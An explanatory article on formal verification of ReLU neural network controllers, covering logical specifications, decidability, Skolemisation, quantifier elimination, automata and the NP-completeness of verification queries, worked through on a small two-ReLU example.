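# Terminating verification of neural network specifications

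## What does it mean for the check of a controller's specification to terminate?

Neural network verification means proving mathematically that a trained neural network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given range. Testing alone cannot establish this, because even one sensor reading between −1 and 1 has infinitely many possible values, and a test run covers finitely many of them. Engineers want the stronger guarantee mainly for networks that control something physical, such as an aircraft or a factory robot, because a single bad command for an untested input can hurt people.

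A procedure can provide such a guarantee only if it eventually stops, and faster hardware does not always make it stop. For some combinations of requirement and network, a procedure exists that always stops with the right answer. For others, logicians have proved that no such procedure can exist. For the rest, including some with very common networks, nobody knows whether one exists.

### Networks and controllers

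*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a matrix A of weights, adds a list b of biases and applies an activation function f. Its output, f(A·x + b), is the next layer's input. The whole network N is therefore a function from m real numbers to n real numbers. It has no loops or memory, so the same input always gives the same output. The weights and biases are rational numbers (fractions), so a verifier can store them exactly.

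Without activation functions, the layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The most important activation function for verification is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Because its graph consists of two straight pieces, a network built from ReLUs is also piecewise linear, meaning that its input range divides into finitely many regions and the output is linear in the inputs within each region.

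A controller here is a network that maps a measured state to a command. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) describes one such controller, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that verification researchers have studied since 2017. Its inputs are the speeds of the two aircraft, the distance between them, two angles and the previous action. It gives a score to each of five choices (left, right, strong left, strong right, do nothing), and the aircraft takes the choice with the lowest score.

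A far smaller controller is enough to follow the ideas by hand. It has one input, one output and two ReLUs:

N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), for x in [−1, 1].

Up to x = 0, both ReLUs are 0, and so is the command. Between 0 and 0.5, only ReLU(x) is active, so the command equals x. Above 0.5, the other term subtracts 2(x − 0.5), so the command becomes 1 − x and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The command therefore peaks at 0.5, which satisfies the requirement that it never exceed 0.6.

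This kind of inspection fails almost immediately on less tidy networks. Bollig compares two networks of the same shape, each with three ReLUs. One has weights of 1, −1 and 0 and computes the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03, and Bollig says only that it is "less clear" what it computes.

### Specifications as formulas

Proving a network correct requires a definition of correct behavior. For many of the tasks networks do well, nobody can realistically write one. Bollig points out that a person who could define mathematically which pictures show a cat would probably not need the network. Verification therefore checks narrower properties that people can write down. Choosing these properties still takes expert knowledge, and some researchers, including Albarghouthi, think specification is harder than verification.

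A specification is a logical formula that fixes how a network's outputs must relate to its inputs. The formulas in question are first-order formulas over the real numbers. Their variables stand for real numbers. They combine comparisons such as x ≤ 3 with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (⇒), and they may contain the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"). "First-order" means that the quantifiers range over individual numbers, never over functions or sets of numbers. Small changes in such formulas matter a great deal. The formula

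∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y))

is true, since between any two different reals lies another. Without the condition x < y it becomes ∀x ∀y ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y), which is false: for x = 2 and y = 1 there is no such z.

Linear real arithmetic, or LRA, is the part of this language that allows addition, comparison and multiplication by rational constants, as in 3x + 2y ≤ 7, but not multiplication of one variable by another, as in x·y ≤ 7. Bollig adds the atom N(x) = y, which is true exactly when the network N, given the value of x, outputs the value of y (x and y may each be a list of variables). Deployed networks compute with finite-precision numbers, but Albarghouthi notes that machine arithmetic takes more computation to solve than LRA, which is why most verifiers reason about the real-valued function instead.

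The requirement on the small controller is an output bound, and the atom lets one write it as a formula:

∀x ∀y ((−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ N(x) = y) ⇒ y ≤ 0.6).

This means that for every x in the range, the network's command y is at most 0.6. One of the aircraft specifications has the same form. If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, and the aircraft is fast, the score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500. This requirement is meant to keep the system from overreacting to a distant intruder.

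Robustness around an input is the requirement that a small measurement error has only a small effect. At x = 0.3 the small controller's command is 0.3. The formula

∀x ∀y ((0.2 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 0.4 ∧ N(x) = y) ⇒ (0.2 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0.4))

limits the change in the command to 0.1 when the sensor is off by at most 0.1. It holds, because N(x) = x on that whole stretch. For an image classifier the analogous requirement is that the predicted label stays the same when no pixel changes by more than some small amount.

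A requirement that from every state some safe action exists has a different shape. Suppose a network M takes a state x and a candidate command u, and predicts the distance d to the nearest obstacle. The specification is then

∀x ((−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1) ⇒ ∃u ∃d (−1 ≤ u ∧ u ≤ 1 ∧ M(x, u) = d ∧ d ≥ 0.1)).

Here an "exists" sits inside a "for all", so the safe command u may differ from state to state. The formula is true if some rule, which logicians call a Skolem function, chooses a safe u for every state x.

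### Why a verifier looks for a violation

Nobody can check a "for all" over the reals one number at a time, so a verifier negates the specification and looks for an input that breaks it. This loses nothing. As Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, state the underlying fact, a formula is valid exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. The negated output bound is

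∃x ∃y (−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ N(x) = y ∧ y > 0.6).

This is the query, the formula that the verifier passes to a solver. Isac and colleagues write its general form as N(x) = y ∧ P(x, y), where P describes the unwanted combinations of input and output. A model of a formula is an assignment of values to its variables that makes the formula true, and a formula is satisfiable if it has a model.

There are two useful answers to a query. The first is "satisfiable", which comes with a model that serves as a counterexample to the specification. An engineer can run the network on that input and watch the requirement fail. If the limit on the small controller had been 0.4 instead of 0.6, x = 0.5, y = 0.5 would have been such a model. The second is "unsatisfiable", which means that no input violates the specification, so it holds.

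For the limit of 0.6 one can reach that answer by hand. Where x ≤ 0, the query requires 0 > 0.6. Between 0 and 0.5 it requires x > 0.6, and beyond 0.5 it requires 1 − x > 0.6, that is, x < 0.4. Each case is a contradiction and there are no others, so three short arguments dispose of infinitely many inputs. (The answers are not equally easy to trust. One run of the network confirms a counterexample, but no number of runs confirms that there is none.)

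Negating the safe-action specification gives a harder kind of query, in which the verifier must find a state x where every command u fails. After finding a candidate x, it must still prove that no command works there.

### What a solver can promise

Isac and colleagues call a verification algorithm sound if its answers are always correct, and complete if it terminates on every query. In practice, a "complete solver" has both properties, so given enough time, it stops with a correct answer on every query of its class.

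Some useful methods stop quickly but lack this property. Interval reasoning, for example, tracks only the lowest and highest value each part of a network can take. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), so the method concludes that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This bound is correct, but it does not settle whether the command can exceed 0.6. The method ignores the fact that the two ReLUs share an input, which prevents the first term from being 1 while the second is 0. It can therefore only return "unknown".

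Completeness is a property of a program, while decidability is a property of a class of problems. A class is decidable if some procedure stops with the right yes or no on every instance. Semi-decidability is weaker and requires only a procedure that stops on every yes instance, though it may run forever on a no instance.

Trial and error illustrates the difference. To find out whether the query for the small controller has a model, a verifier could try the fractions in [−1, 1] in order of their denominators: 0, 1, −1, 1/2 and so on. This search will find a violation if there is one because, as Albarghouthi explains, a satisfiable LRA formula with rational constants always has a rational model. The search stops at the fourth fraction if the limit is 0.4, but never stops if the limit is 0.6, and an observer can never tell whether the next fraction would end it. If the verifier also had a procedure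 that always stops when there is no model, it could run the two side by side and wait for one to finish, which would make the problem decidable.

### Stopping in principle and stopping in time

Bollig proves that a decision procedure exists for ReLU networks with specifications in LRA. Decidability guarantees that the procedure terminates but doesn't limit how long it takes, so a procedure that needs a trillion years still counts.

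The case analysis above suggests that most of the time goes into checking combinations of ReLU states. Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so two ReLUs allow four combinations, of which the small controller uses three (x cannot be below 0 and above 0.5 at once). A network with 300 ReLUs allows 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. Good solvers skip most of them, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Bollig shows that, for ReLU networks, deciding whether a query with only "exists" quantifiers has a model is NP-complete.

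A problem is NP-complete if a computer can check any proposed solution quickly and every other problem with quickly checkable solutions translates into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them, but nobody has found such a method or proved that none exists.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and people sometimes read too much into it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects that no fast general method exists, but stresses that solvers could still work fine on the problems people care about. Albarghouthi likewise notes that linear real arithmetic (LRA) has algorithms that scale to large formulas even though it is NP-complete. Whether a particular controller's query finishes in a practical amount of time is an empirical question.

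### Where termination is at risk

The logic used to write the specification is one reason the check may not terminate. Satisfiability is undecidable for first-order logic in general, a result Albarghouthi credits to Alonzo Church in 1936, and seemingly small changes can make a decidable theory undecidable. Bollig notes that the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication is decidable, but the theory of the natural numbers with the same operations is not.

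The choice of activation function can also remove the guarantee that the check terminates. Isac and colleagues prove that deciding queries about networks with a set of activation functions that includes sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s, which asks whether an algorithm can decide the theory of the real numbers with exponentiation. The known positive answer depends on Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, which *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) still assumes.

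The check may not terminate because a controller acts repeatedly, and each command changes the next state it measures. A specification may therefore cover runs of any length, for example by requiring that whenever a reading rises above a threshold, it soon falls back below it. Bollig shows that for recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, even a basic question about input sequences of unbounded length is undecidable.

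The size of a network affects only whether the check terminates in practice. A query about a network with millions of parameters can be decidable in theory even though no existing solver will finish it.

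## When do Skolemisation and refutation guarantee an answer?

The practice of negating a statement and looking for a contradiction comes from a general method of first-order logic. The method eventually proves every valid formula. On other formulas it may run forever, and whether it does depends largely on how many different expressions it can substitute for a variable.

### The classical method

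Suppose S(u, s) means that command u is safe in state s. The claim that if one command is safe in every state, then every state has a safe command, becomes

(∃u ∀s S(u, s)) ⇒ (∀t ∃v S(v, t)).

In classical logic, a formula is valid only if it is true whatever objects the variables range over and whatever S means, so a proof can rely only on the formula's form.

The method starts by negating the formula. An "if … then" is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so the negation is

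(∃u ∀s S(u, s)) ∧ (∃t ∀v ¬S(v, t)).

The next step moves all quantifiers to the front, which logicians call prenex form:

∃u ∃t ∀s ∀v (S(u, s) ∧ ¬S(v, t)).

Skolemisation then removes every "there exists". Here no "for all" stands before u or t, so each is just some particular object, and it is enough to give these objects new names, a and b. What remains has to hold for all s and v:

S(a, s) ∧ ¬S(v, b).

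The last step is to replace the remaining variables with particular objects and look for a contradiction. Replacing s with b and v with a gives S(a, b) ∧ ¬S(a, b), which is impossible. The negation therefore has no model, and the original claim is valid.

Skolemisation can replace a variable with a new name only if its "there exists" is at the very front. If "there exists y" comes after "for all x", the right y may depend on x, so Skolemisation replaces y with a new function of x. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001), a formula begins ∀x ∃y ∀z ∃u ∀v. Here y becomes f(x), and u becomes g(x, z) because x and z both come before u.

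Skolemisation preserves whether a formula has a model, although the new formula is not equivalent to the original. For example, it replaces ∀x ∃y R(x, y) with ∀x R(x, f(x)), which can be false even when every x has a suitable y, because f(x) may be a different y. Any model of the original becomes a model of the Skolemised formula if we define f(x) to be a suitable y for each x, and any model of the Skolemised formula is already a model of the original. Refutation depends only on whether a model exists, so the Skolemised formula can be refuted exactly when the original can.

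### Herbrand's theorem

It took a little insight to see that b should replace s and a should replace v. A program can instead try all the ground terms, which are expressions without variables built from the available names and functions, such as a, f(a) and g(a, f(a)). Replacing each variable in the Skolemised formula with a ground term produces a ground instance.

Jacques Herbrand showed in 1930 that these candidates are enough. If a Skolemised formula has no model, some finite set of its ground instances is contradictory. A program can detect the contradiction with a truth table, because ground instances contain no variables, so S(a, b) and S(a, a) are separate statements that are each true or false.

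The theorem follows from the compactness theorem of propositional logic. If no finite set of instances is contradictory, then by compactness we can mark every statement of this kind as true or false so that all the instances are true. This marking gives a model whose objects are the ground terms, where S holds for two terms exactly when the corresponding statement is marked true. A formula without a model must therefore have a finite contradictory set of instances.

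The theorem gives a procedure that lists the ground terms, adds one instance at a time and checks for a contradiction after each. The procedure eventually finds a contradiction if and only if the original formula is valid, so validity is semi-decidable. If the formula is not valid, the procedure stops only if it runs out of instances.

Turning the claim about safe commands around shows how the search can go on forever. If every state has a safe command, it does not follow that one command is safe in every state, since two states may need different commands. Negating this false claim and Skolemising each half gives

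S(f(s), s) ∧ ¬S(v, g(v)).

Here f(s) is a command that is safe in state s, and g(v) is a state in which command v is unsafe. Starting from a single name c, the ground terms are c, f(c), g(c), f(f(c)), f(g(c)) and so on without end. A contradiction would require the same statement to be both asserted and denied, which would need v = f(s) and s = g(v). Then v would equal f(g(v)), which is impossible because no finite expression contains itself. The procedure therefore keeps adding instances forever without finding a contradiction.

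A better procedure would detect this. In 1965 John Alan Robinson combined resolution, a rule that cancels a statement against its negation, with unification, which computes the substitutions that make two statements match. On the false claim, unification finds no match and the search stops at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls direct enumeration of ground terms "hopelessly inefficient". It also gives a small theorem for which resolution takes 21 steps with a brute-force search and eight with a more disciplined one. But no such improvement can make the search stop on every invalid formula, because that would give a decision procedure for first-order logic, which Church proved impossible.

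### Formulas without function symbols

Paul Bernays and Moses Schönfinkel identified a fragment in which the search always ends. Its formulas have the form ∃…∃ ∀…∀, with every "there exists" before every "for all", and contain no function symbols. Skolemising such a formula introduces names but no functions, so there are only finitely many ground terms. With n names and m universal variables, there are nᵐ instances.

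The first claim about safe commands, once negated, belongs to this fragment. It has two names, a and b, and two universal variables, s and v, which makes four instances. A program can write down all four, check them together and stop whatever the outcome. If they had not been contradictory, the truth values that satisfied them would have described a model with just two objects. (Finite can still be large: ten names and six variables give a million instances.)

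A single function symbol is enough to remove the guarantee, because one name c and one function f generate the infinite sequence of terms c, f(c), f(f(c)), and so on. The order in which one moves quantifiers to the front can also matter. The two halves of the negated claim share no variables, so ∃u ∀s ∃t ∀v would be an equally correct order. Skolemisation would then replace t with g(s), because t comes after s, and there would be infinitely many terms. Herbrand's theorem would still guarantee that the search finds the contradiction, but a search that failed to find one would never run out of instances to check.

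Since the method works on the negation, the fragment covers specifications of the form ∀…∀ ∃…∃. The requirement that every state x has a safe command u has this form, but it falls outside the fragment because it contains arithmetic. Addition is a function symbol, so it can build endlessly many terms from 1, such as 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1. Any guarantee that a check of this requirement terminates must come from properties of the arithmetic.

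### Choosing test points for real variables

A controller's specification is about the real numbers, and symbols such as + and ≤ have their usual meaning. Two statements can therefore contradict each other even if they don't have the form of a statement and its negation. For example, no real number satisfies both x < 0.2 and x > 0.3.

Fixing the domain also makes every sentence (a formula in which a quantifier binds each variable) either true or false. For linear real arithmetic (LRA), a known list of axioms is enough to prove or disprove every sentence. A program could therefore try to refute a sentence and its negation in parallel, and one attempt would have to succeed. This proves that LRA is decidable, but the method is impractical for verification.

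Quantifier elimination is more direct. It rewrites a formula into an equivalent one without quantifiers, and it can do this because an "exists" over infinitely many reals comes down to finitely many cases. The formula from earlier about a number between two others,

∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)),

is a convenient example. Hold x and y fixed. The formula compares z only with x and with y, and these two values cut the number line into a few points and open intervals. Within each piece, moving z does not change the truth of any comparison. One test value from each piece is therefore enough.

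Jeanne Ferrante and Charles Rackoff proposed a method that tests the values where the line is cut, the midpoints between them, and a point far out on each side. Here, substituting the midpoint z = (x + y)/2 gives x < (x + y)/2 and (x + y)/2 < y, which both simplify to x < y. The other test points make the condition false, so ∃z (x < z ∧ z < y) is equivalent to x < y. The whole formula becomes ∀x ∀y (x < y ⇒ x < y), which is true. Bollig gives the same midpoint as an explicit replacement for z, which makes it a Skolem function written in the language of LRA.

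Rüdiger Loos and Volker Weispfenning's method instead uses points just to the right of each cut. For this formula it tries z = x + ε, where ε is a positive quantity smaller than every positive real. Then x < x + ε is true, and x + ε < y means the same as x < y. The method rewrites whole comparisons in this way, so ε does not appear in the final formula. *Identifying the Parametric Occurrence of Multiple Steady States for some Biological Networks* (2019) calls the technique virtual substitution and traces such substitution methods back to a 1988 article by Weispfenning.

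If the formula compares z with k different expressions, Loos and Weispfenning's algorithm needs at most 2k + 1 test points: each expression, a point just above each, and one below them all. Ferrante and Rackoff's algorithm, which takes all midpoints, needs roughly k²/2. In the benchmarks of *Automatic Modular Abstractions for Template Numerical Constraints* (2010), Loos and Weispfenning's algorithm was generally much faster, although Ferrante and Rackoff's is better known.

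For a "for all", every test point has to satisfy the formula instead of at least one. *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2016) works through

∀y (y ≥ x ⇒ y ≥ 1),

which is true when every number from x upwards is at least 1. The test points for y are x, x + ε, 1, 1 + ε and −∞. Substituting x or x + ε gives x ≥ 1, and the other three substitutions give something that is always true. The quantified formula is therefore equivalent to x ≥ 1.

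These substitutions are instances of the universal formula, just as in Herbrand's method. The difference is that the candidates come from the formula's own comparisons, so one knows in advance that there are finitely many and that they suffice. (They need not be fixed numbers. The test point x moves with x.)

A procedure can eliminate the innermost quantifier in this way, then the next one out, until no variables remain and it only has to compare numbers. It always stops, because a formula has finitely many quantifiers and each elimination uses finitely many test points. This works for any number of quantifier alternations, though the formula may become very large.

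### A network is its own Skolem function

Many specifications of networks look as if they contain an alternation when they do not. Suppose φ(x, y) expresses that output y is acceptable for input x. "For every input there is an output that the network produces and that is acceptable" has an "exists" inside a "for all". But a network produces exactly one output for each input, which makes the following two formulas equivalent:

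∀x ∃y (N(x) = y ∧ φ(x, y))

∀x ∀y (N(x) = y ⇒ φ(x, y)).

If the upper formula is true, the network has an acceptable output for each x. This is its only output for that x, so the lower formula is also true. Conversely, if the lower formula is true, any output the network has for x is acceptable. The network has an output for each x, so the upper formula is also true.

The argument requires the network to have exactly one output for each input. If N had no output at some x, the lower formula would be vacuously true there and the upper one false. If N could return different outputs for the same x, as a randomised program can, and only some were acceptable, the upper formula would be true there and the lower one false.

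Both formulas amount to ∀x φ(x, N(x)), so N itself is the Skolem function for y, and its weights determine it completely. In the classical method, a Skolem function is a new symbol about which nothing is known, so the search has to allow for every function it could stand for. This difference matters because adding quantifiers to linear integer arithmetic with unknown functions may make it undecidable, as *A Survey of Satisfiability Modulo Theory* notes. Solvers still attempt such formulas by choosing instances heuristically, but they may keep producing instances forever.

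Negating the lower formula gives ∃x ∃y (N(x) = y ∧ ¬φ(x, y)). If φ contains no quantifiers, every variable in this query is existential, so Skolemising it introduces only names for one unknown input and its output.

Bollig writes specifications in both ways. The requirement that a network computes the maximum of its inputs uses "for all y" and an implication. The requirement that reordering the inputs leaves the output unchanged uses "exists y" instead. For all inputs, there must be one y that the network outputs for every ordering. Since that y can only be the output for the original ordering, "for all y" would work equally well.

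The same reasoning applies inside the network. To translate N(x) = y into LRA, Bollig introduces an extra variable z for the value that enters each ReLU. For the second ReLU of the small controller, with output r, this gives

∃z (z = x − 0.5 ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ r = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ r = z))).

Negating this formula directly would turn ∃z into ∀z, which could bring a quantifier alternation back into queries that require the network *not* to produce a certain output. Bollig avoids this by writing "the output of N at x is not y" as "N outputs some z at x, and z differs from y". The quantifier can stay existential because x uniquely determines each inner value.

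### An alternation that remains

The trick fails when a specification fixes the output and requires a suitable input to exist. Bollig's example is surjectivity, the property that a network can produce every possible output, which has the form ∀y ∃x N(x) = y. Here x is the existential variable, and N does not provide a function from y back to x, because an output may come from several inputs or from none. By contrast, injectivity, the property that different inputs never share an output, needs only "for all".

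The small controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) shows both outcomes. Consider the requirement that some sensor reading produces each command between 0 and 0.5:

∀y ((0 ≤ y ∧ y ≤ 0.5) ⇒ ∃x (−1 ≤ x ∧ x ≤ 1 ∧ N(x) = y)).

This is true, and x = y is a Skolem function for it, because N(y) = y throughout that range. Another is x = 1 − y, because the command falls again on the other side of the peak. Replacing x with y removes the "exists" and leaves a requirement that is easy to check. If the upper limit is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the requirement is false, and the command y = 0.55 refutes it because the controller never outputs more than 0.5.

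A solver has to find these answers without anyone telling it where to look. Reynolds, King and Kuncak (2015), in *An Instantiation-Based Approach for Solving Quantified Linear Arithmetic*, describe a procedure for formulas with one alternation. Applied to the controller, it begins with the negated requirement, which is true if some command y in the range has no input that produces it. Written out without ReLUs, "x produces y" means

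(−1 ≤ x ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 ∧ y = x) ∨ (0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 ∧ y = 1 − x).

Reynolds and colleagues' procedure might first find that x = 0.3 produces y = 0.3. It then checks which bound fixes the value of x. Here x = 0.3 lies in the middle piece, where x equals y, so the procedure adds the instance "y does not produce y", which excludes every command from 0 to 0.5 at once. For the limit of 0.5, the constraints are now contradictory, so the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable, and the requirement holds. If the procedure had instead added "0.3 does not produce y", it would have excluded only y = 0.3, and a solver that continued this way would never finish.

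For the limit of 0.6, the same instance leaves the interval 0.5 < y ≤ 0.6. The solver finds no input that produces a command in that interval, so any y in it, such as the midpoint 0.55, is a counterexample.

The procedure of Reynolds and colleagues gives a correct answer whenever it stops, however it chooses its instances. It is certain to stop if it chooses them from a finite set of expressions and never picks one that the constraints already cover. For LRA, the test points of Loos and Weispfenning or of Ferrante and Rackoff provide such a set, and the procedure tries them only as needed. On benchmarks from model checking, static analysis and program synthesis, their implementation outperformed the existing tools for quantified linear arithmetic.

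The refutation also yields the Skolem function. In the controller example, the expression x = y led to the contradiction, so it is the function. If a refutation uses several expressions, Reynolds and colleagues combine them into a chain of conditions that uses the last expression where it works, otherwise the one before it, and so on. If an expression contains ε, turning the result into a function that a computer can evaluate takes extra work.

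The safe-action specification requires every state x to have a command u that keeps the distance d to the nearest obstacle at 0.1 or more. The quantifier on d causes no difficulty, because the network M determines d. The quantifier on u is difficult, because M predicts what a command would lead to but does not choose the command. A Skolem function for u would give a safe command for every x, so it would be a control rule. Similarly, finding a winning strategy in a two-player game reduces to constructing Skolem functions, according to *Skolem Functions for Factored Formulas* (2015).

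Engineers who have already trained a controller C can replace u with C(x) and check, for all x in the range, that C(x) lies between −1 and 1 and that M(x, C(x)) ≥ 0.1. This check has no quantifier alternation, and its success proves the original specification. If it fails, C is a bad rule, but a better one may exist.

### Skolemisation under other names

Papers on network verifiers seldom mention Skolemisation, because it is simple for most queries. If a formula has only "exists" quantifiers at the front, Skolemising it means dropping them and treating the variables as constants. The standard query format already omits these quantifiers. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines version 2.0 of the format, in which a query declares variables for a network's inputs and outputs and then lists quantifier-free conditions on them. The format also treats each network as a mathematical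 function, so the inputs determine the outputs. This lets a network serve as its own Skolem function.

The term is more common in neighboring fields where alternation is unavoidable. A safety shield is a component that replaces a controller's unsafe commands, so its designers have to know that a safe replacement exists in each state. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) defines Skolem functions explicitly and relies on them to remove quantifier alternation. Tools for specifying networks often exclude requirements with alternating quantifiers. For example, the *Quantifiers* page in the documentation for Vehicle, a specification language, lists surjectivity as a property that users are not allowed to write.

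## Which specifications of ReLU networks are decidable, and at what cost?

For ReLU networks, a single procedure decides every specification in linear real arithmetic (LRA), whatever the order of its quantifiers. Its running time depends mainly on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate.

### Translating a network into arithmetic

Bollig calls LRA together with the atom N(x) = y *neural network logic*. One formula may mention several networks. An engineer who wants to replace a large network N₁ with a smaller N₂ could check that both give the same output on a range R:

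∀x ∀y ∀z ((R(x) ∧ N₁(x) = y ∧ N₂(x) = z) ⇒ y = z).

The logic can also express that a network sorts its inputs, or that a loan decision stays the same for two applicants who differ only in a sensitive feature such as gender.

To decide such formulas, Bollig replaces each network atom with plain LRA, one layer at a time. For a layer without an activation function, the formula states that each output equals its bias plus the weighted sum of the inputs. For a ReLU layer, it also distinguishes whether each sum is above zero. Two layers combine through a list h of intermediate values:

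∃h (first layer turns x into h ∧ second layer turns h into y).

For the small controller N(x) = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5), this gives

∃h₁ ∃h₂ (h₁ = ReLU(x) ∧ h₂ = ReLU(x − 0.5) ∧ y = h₁ − 2h₂),

where each ReLU equation abbreviates the two cases on either side of zero.

The result is about as long as the description of the network, because each weight and each ReLU adds only a little text. Listing the network's linear regions would also work, but there can be exponentially many. Since LRA is decidable, every specification of ReLU networks in this logic is decidable.

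### Deciding the arithmetic with automata

Quantifier elimination with test points is one way to decide LRA. Bollig instead proves decidability by turning a formula into a simple machine that reads real numbers digit by digit, an approach that goes back to the logician Julius Richard Büchi.

A number becomes an infinite word that consists of a sign, some binary digits, a point and infinitely many more binary digits. The number 6.5 can be written as +110•1000… or +110•0111…, just as 1 can be written as 0.999… in decimal. The machine reads several numbers as rows with their points aligned, one column at a time.

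The machine is a Büchi automaton, which has finitely many states and moves from one to another as it reads each column. It accepts an infinite word if some run on that word passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

Small automata can check the basic arithmetic. To check x + y = z, an automaton reads the digits of the three numbers in parallel, one column at a time. It has to start from the left, because an infinite expansion has no right end, so its state records whether the next column must produce a carry. Multiplication by a constant reduces to addition, since 2y = y + y, 3y = 2y + y, and x = (2/3)·y is equivalent to 3x = 2y.

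Larger formulas correspond to operations on automata:

- For "or", one combines two automata into one that accepts whatever either accepts.
- For "not", one builds an automaton that accepts exactly the words the old one rejects.
- For "there exists z", one erases the row for z. The new automaton accepts the remaining rows if some digits for z would have worked.

"For all" needs no operation of its own, because "for all z" means "there is no z for which not". (After erasing a row, the construction also has to make the automaton ignore leading zeros, since the erased number may have had more digits before the point than the others.)

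Once the quantifiers have removed every row, the automaton no longer reads any numbers. The sentence is true exactly if this automaton accepts anything. A program checks this by searching for a path from the starting state to an accepting state that lies on a loop. The automaton is a finite graph, so the search always ends, and it takes time proportional to the size of the graph.

This graph can be huge. Erasing a row and then applying "not" can make an automaton exponentially larger, and a formula with many alternations repeats this step many times. Bounding the growth at each step separately therefore gives only a tower of exponentials as a limit on the size. However, Bernard Boigelot, Sébastien Jodogne and Pierre Wolper found that a simpler kind of automaton suffices, and Felix Klaedtke proved that the smallest such automaton for an LRA formula has a size at most doubly exponential in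 the formula's length n (roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ).

Automata also make the logic easy to extend. A word encodes a whole number if, for instance, all its digits after the point are 0, which an automaton can check. Specifications that require some command to be a whole number therefore remain decidable.

### Requirements without alternation

Most queries in practice use only the quantifier "there exists", and deciding them is NP-complete. Every satisfiable query of this kind therefore has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly.

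The obvious certificate is the violating input itself, since one can run the network on it and check the output. Guy Katz and colleagues made this argument in the 2017 paper that introduced the solver Reluplex. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in it in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022). The argument does not rule out the possibility that every violating input needs an enormous number of digits, in which case the certificate would not be short.

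Sälzer and Lange use a different certificate, which records for each ReLU whether its input is above or below zero. Given this record, every ReLU is a linear function, and the query becomes a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If the small controller's limit is 0.4, the record "first ReLU active, second inactive" leaves

0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, y = x, y > 0.4,

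and x = 0.5 is a solution. This also closes the gap in the original argument. A solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution of polynomial length, so a short violating input exists after all.

For any fixed number of ReLUs, the number of possible activation patterns is also fixed, so verification takes polynomial time regardless of how many inputs the network has. With ten ReLUs, for example, solving 1,024 linear programs is enough to decide any query.

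A specification with only "for all" quantifiers holds when its negation is unsatisfiable, so checking it is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP are those whose "no" instances have short certificates. A violated specification therefore always has a short certificate of the violation, but nobody knows whether every specification that holds has a short certificate that it holds. If every one did, NP and coNP would be the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

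### Encoding a logic puzzle in a network

NP-completeness also requires NP-hardness, meaning that every problem in NP translates into queries about networks. To prove this, it is enough to translate one problem already known to be NP-complete, usually 3-SAT. An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses such as (A ∨ B ∨ ¬C), each with three variables or negated variables, and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

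The network gets one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. If x stands for A, then 1 − x stands for ¬A. For a clause whose three parts have the values p, q and r, the network computes

1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r).

The result for each clause is 0 if all three of its parts are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The network adds these results, so with m clauses it outputs m exactly when the inputs satisfy every clause.

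However, a network accepts any real numbers as inputs, and the encoding fails for fractions. If every input is ½, every part of every clause is also ½, so each clause yields 1 − ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 1. Even a contradictory list of clauses would then appear satisfiable.

The translation therefore has to force each input to be 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues tried to do so with the expression ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε. They required its value to lie between 0 and ε, and believed that only inputs close to 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange showed that every input between 0 and 1 passes. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for example, both ReLUs are 0. Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a later version. The alternative that Sälzer and Lange propose is

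ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. NP-completeness itself was never in serious doubt, but the first published proofs of it did not work.

Sälzer and Lange then showed that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. Their network for n variables and m clauses restricts all inputs to [0, 1] and computes

y = (sum of |xᵢ − ½| over all inputs) − (sum of ReLU(1 − p − q − r) over all clauses).

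The query requires y = n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum lowers y unless every clause has a true literal. Two ReLUs compute each |xᵢ − ½|, so the hidden layer has 2n + m ReLUs. The problem remains NP-hard for deeper networks whose weights and biases are limited to zero, one positive value and one negative value.

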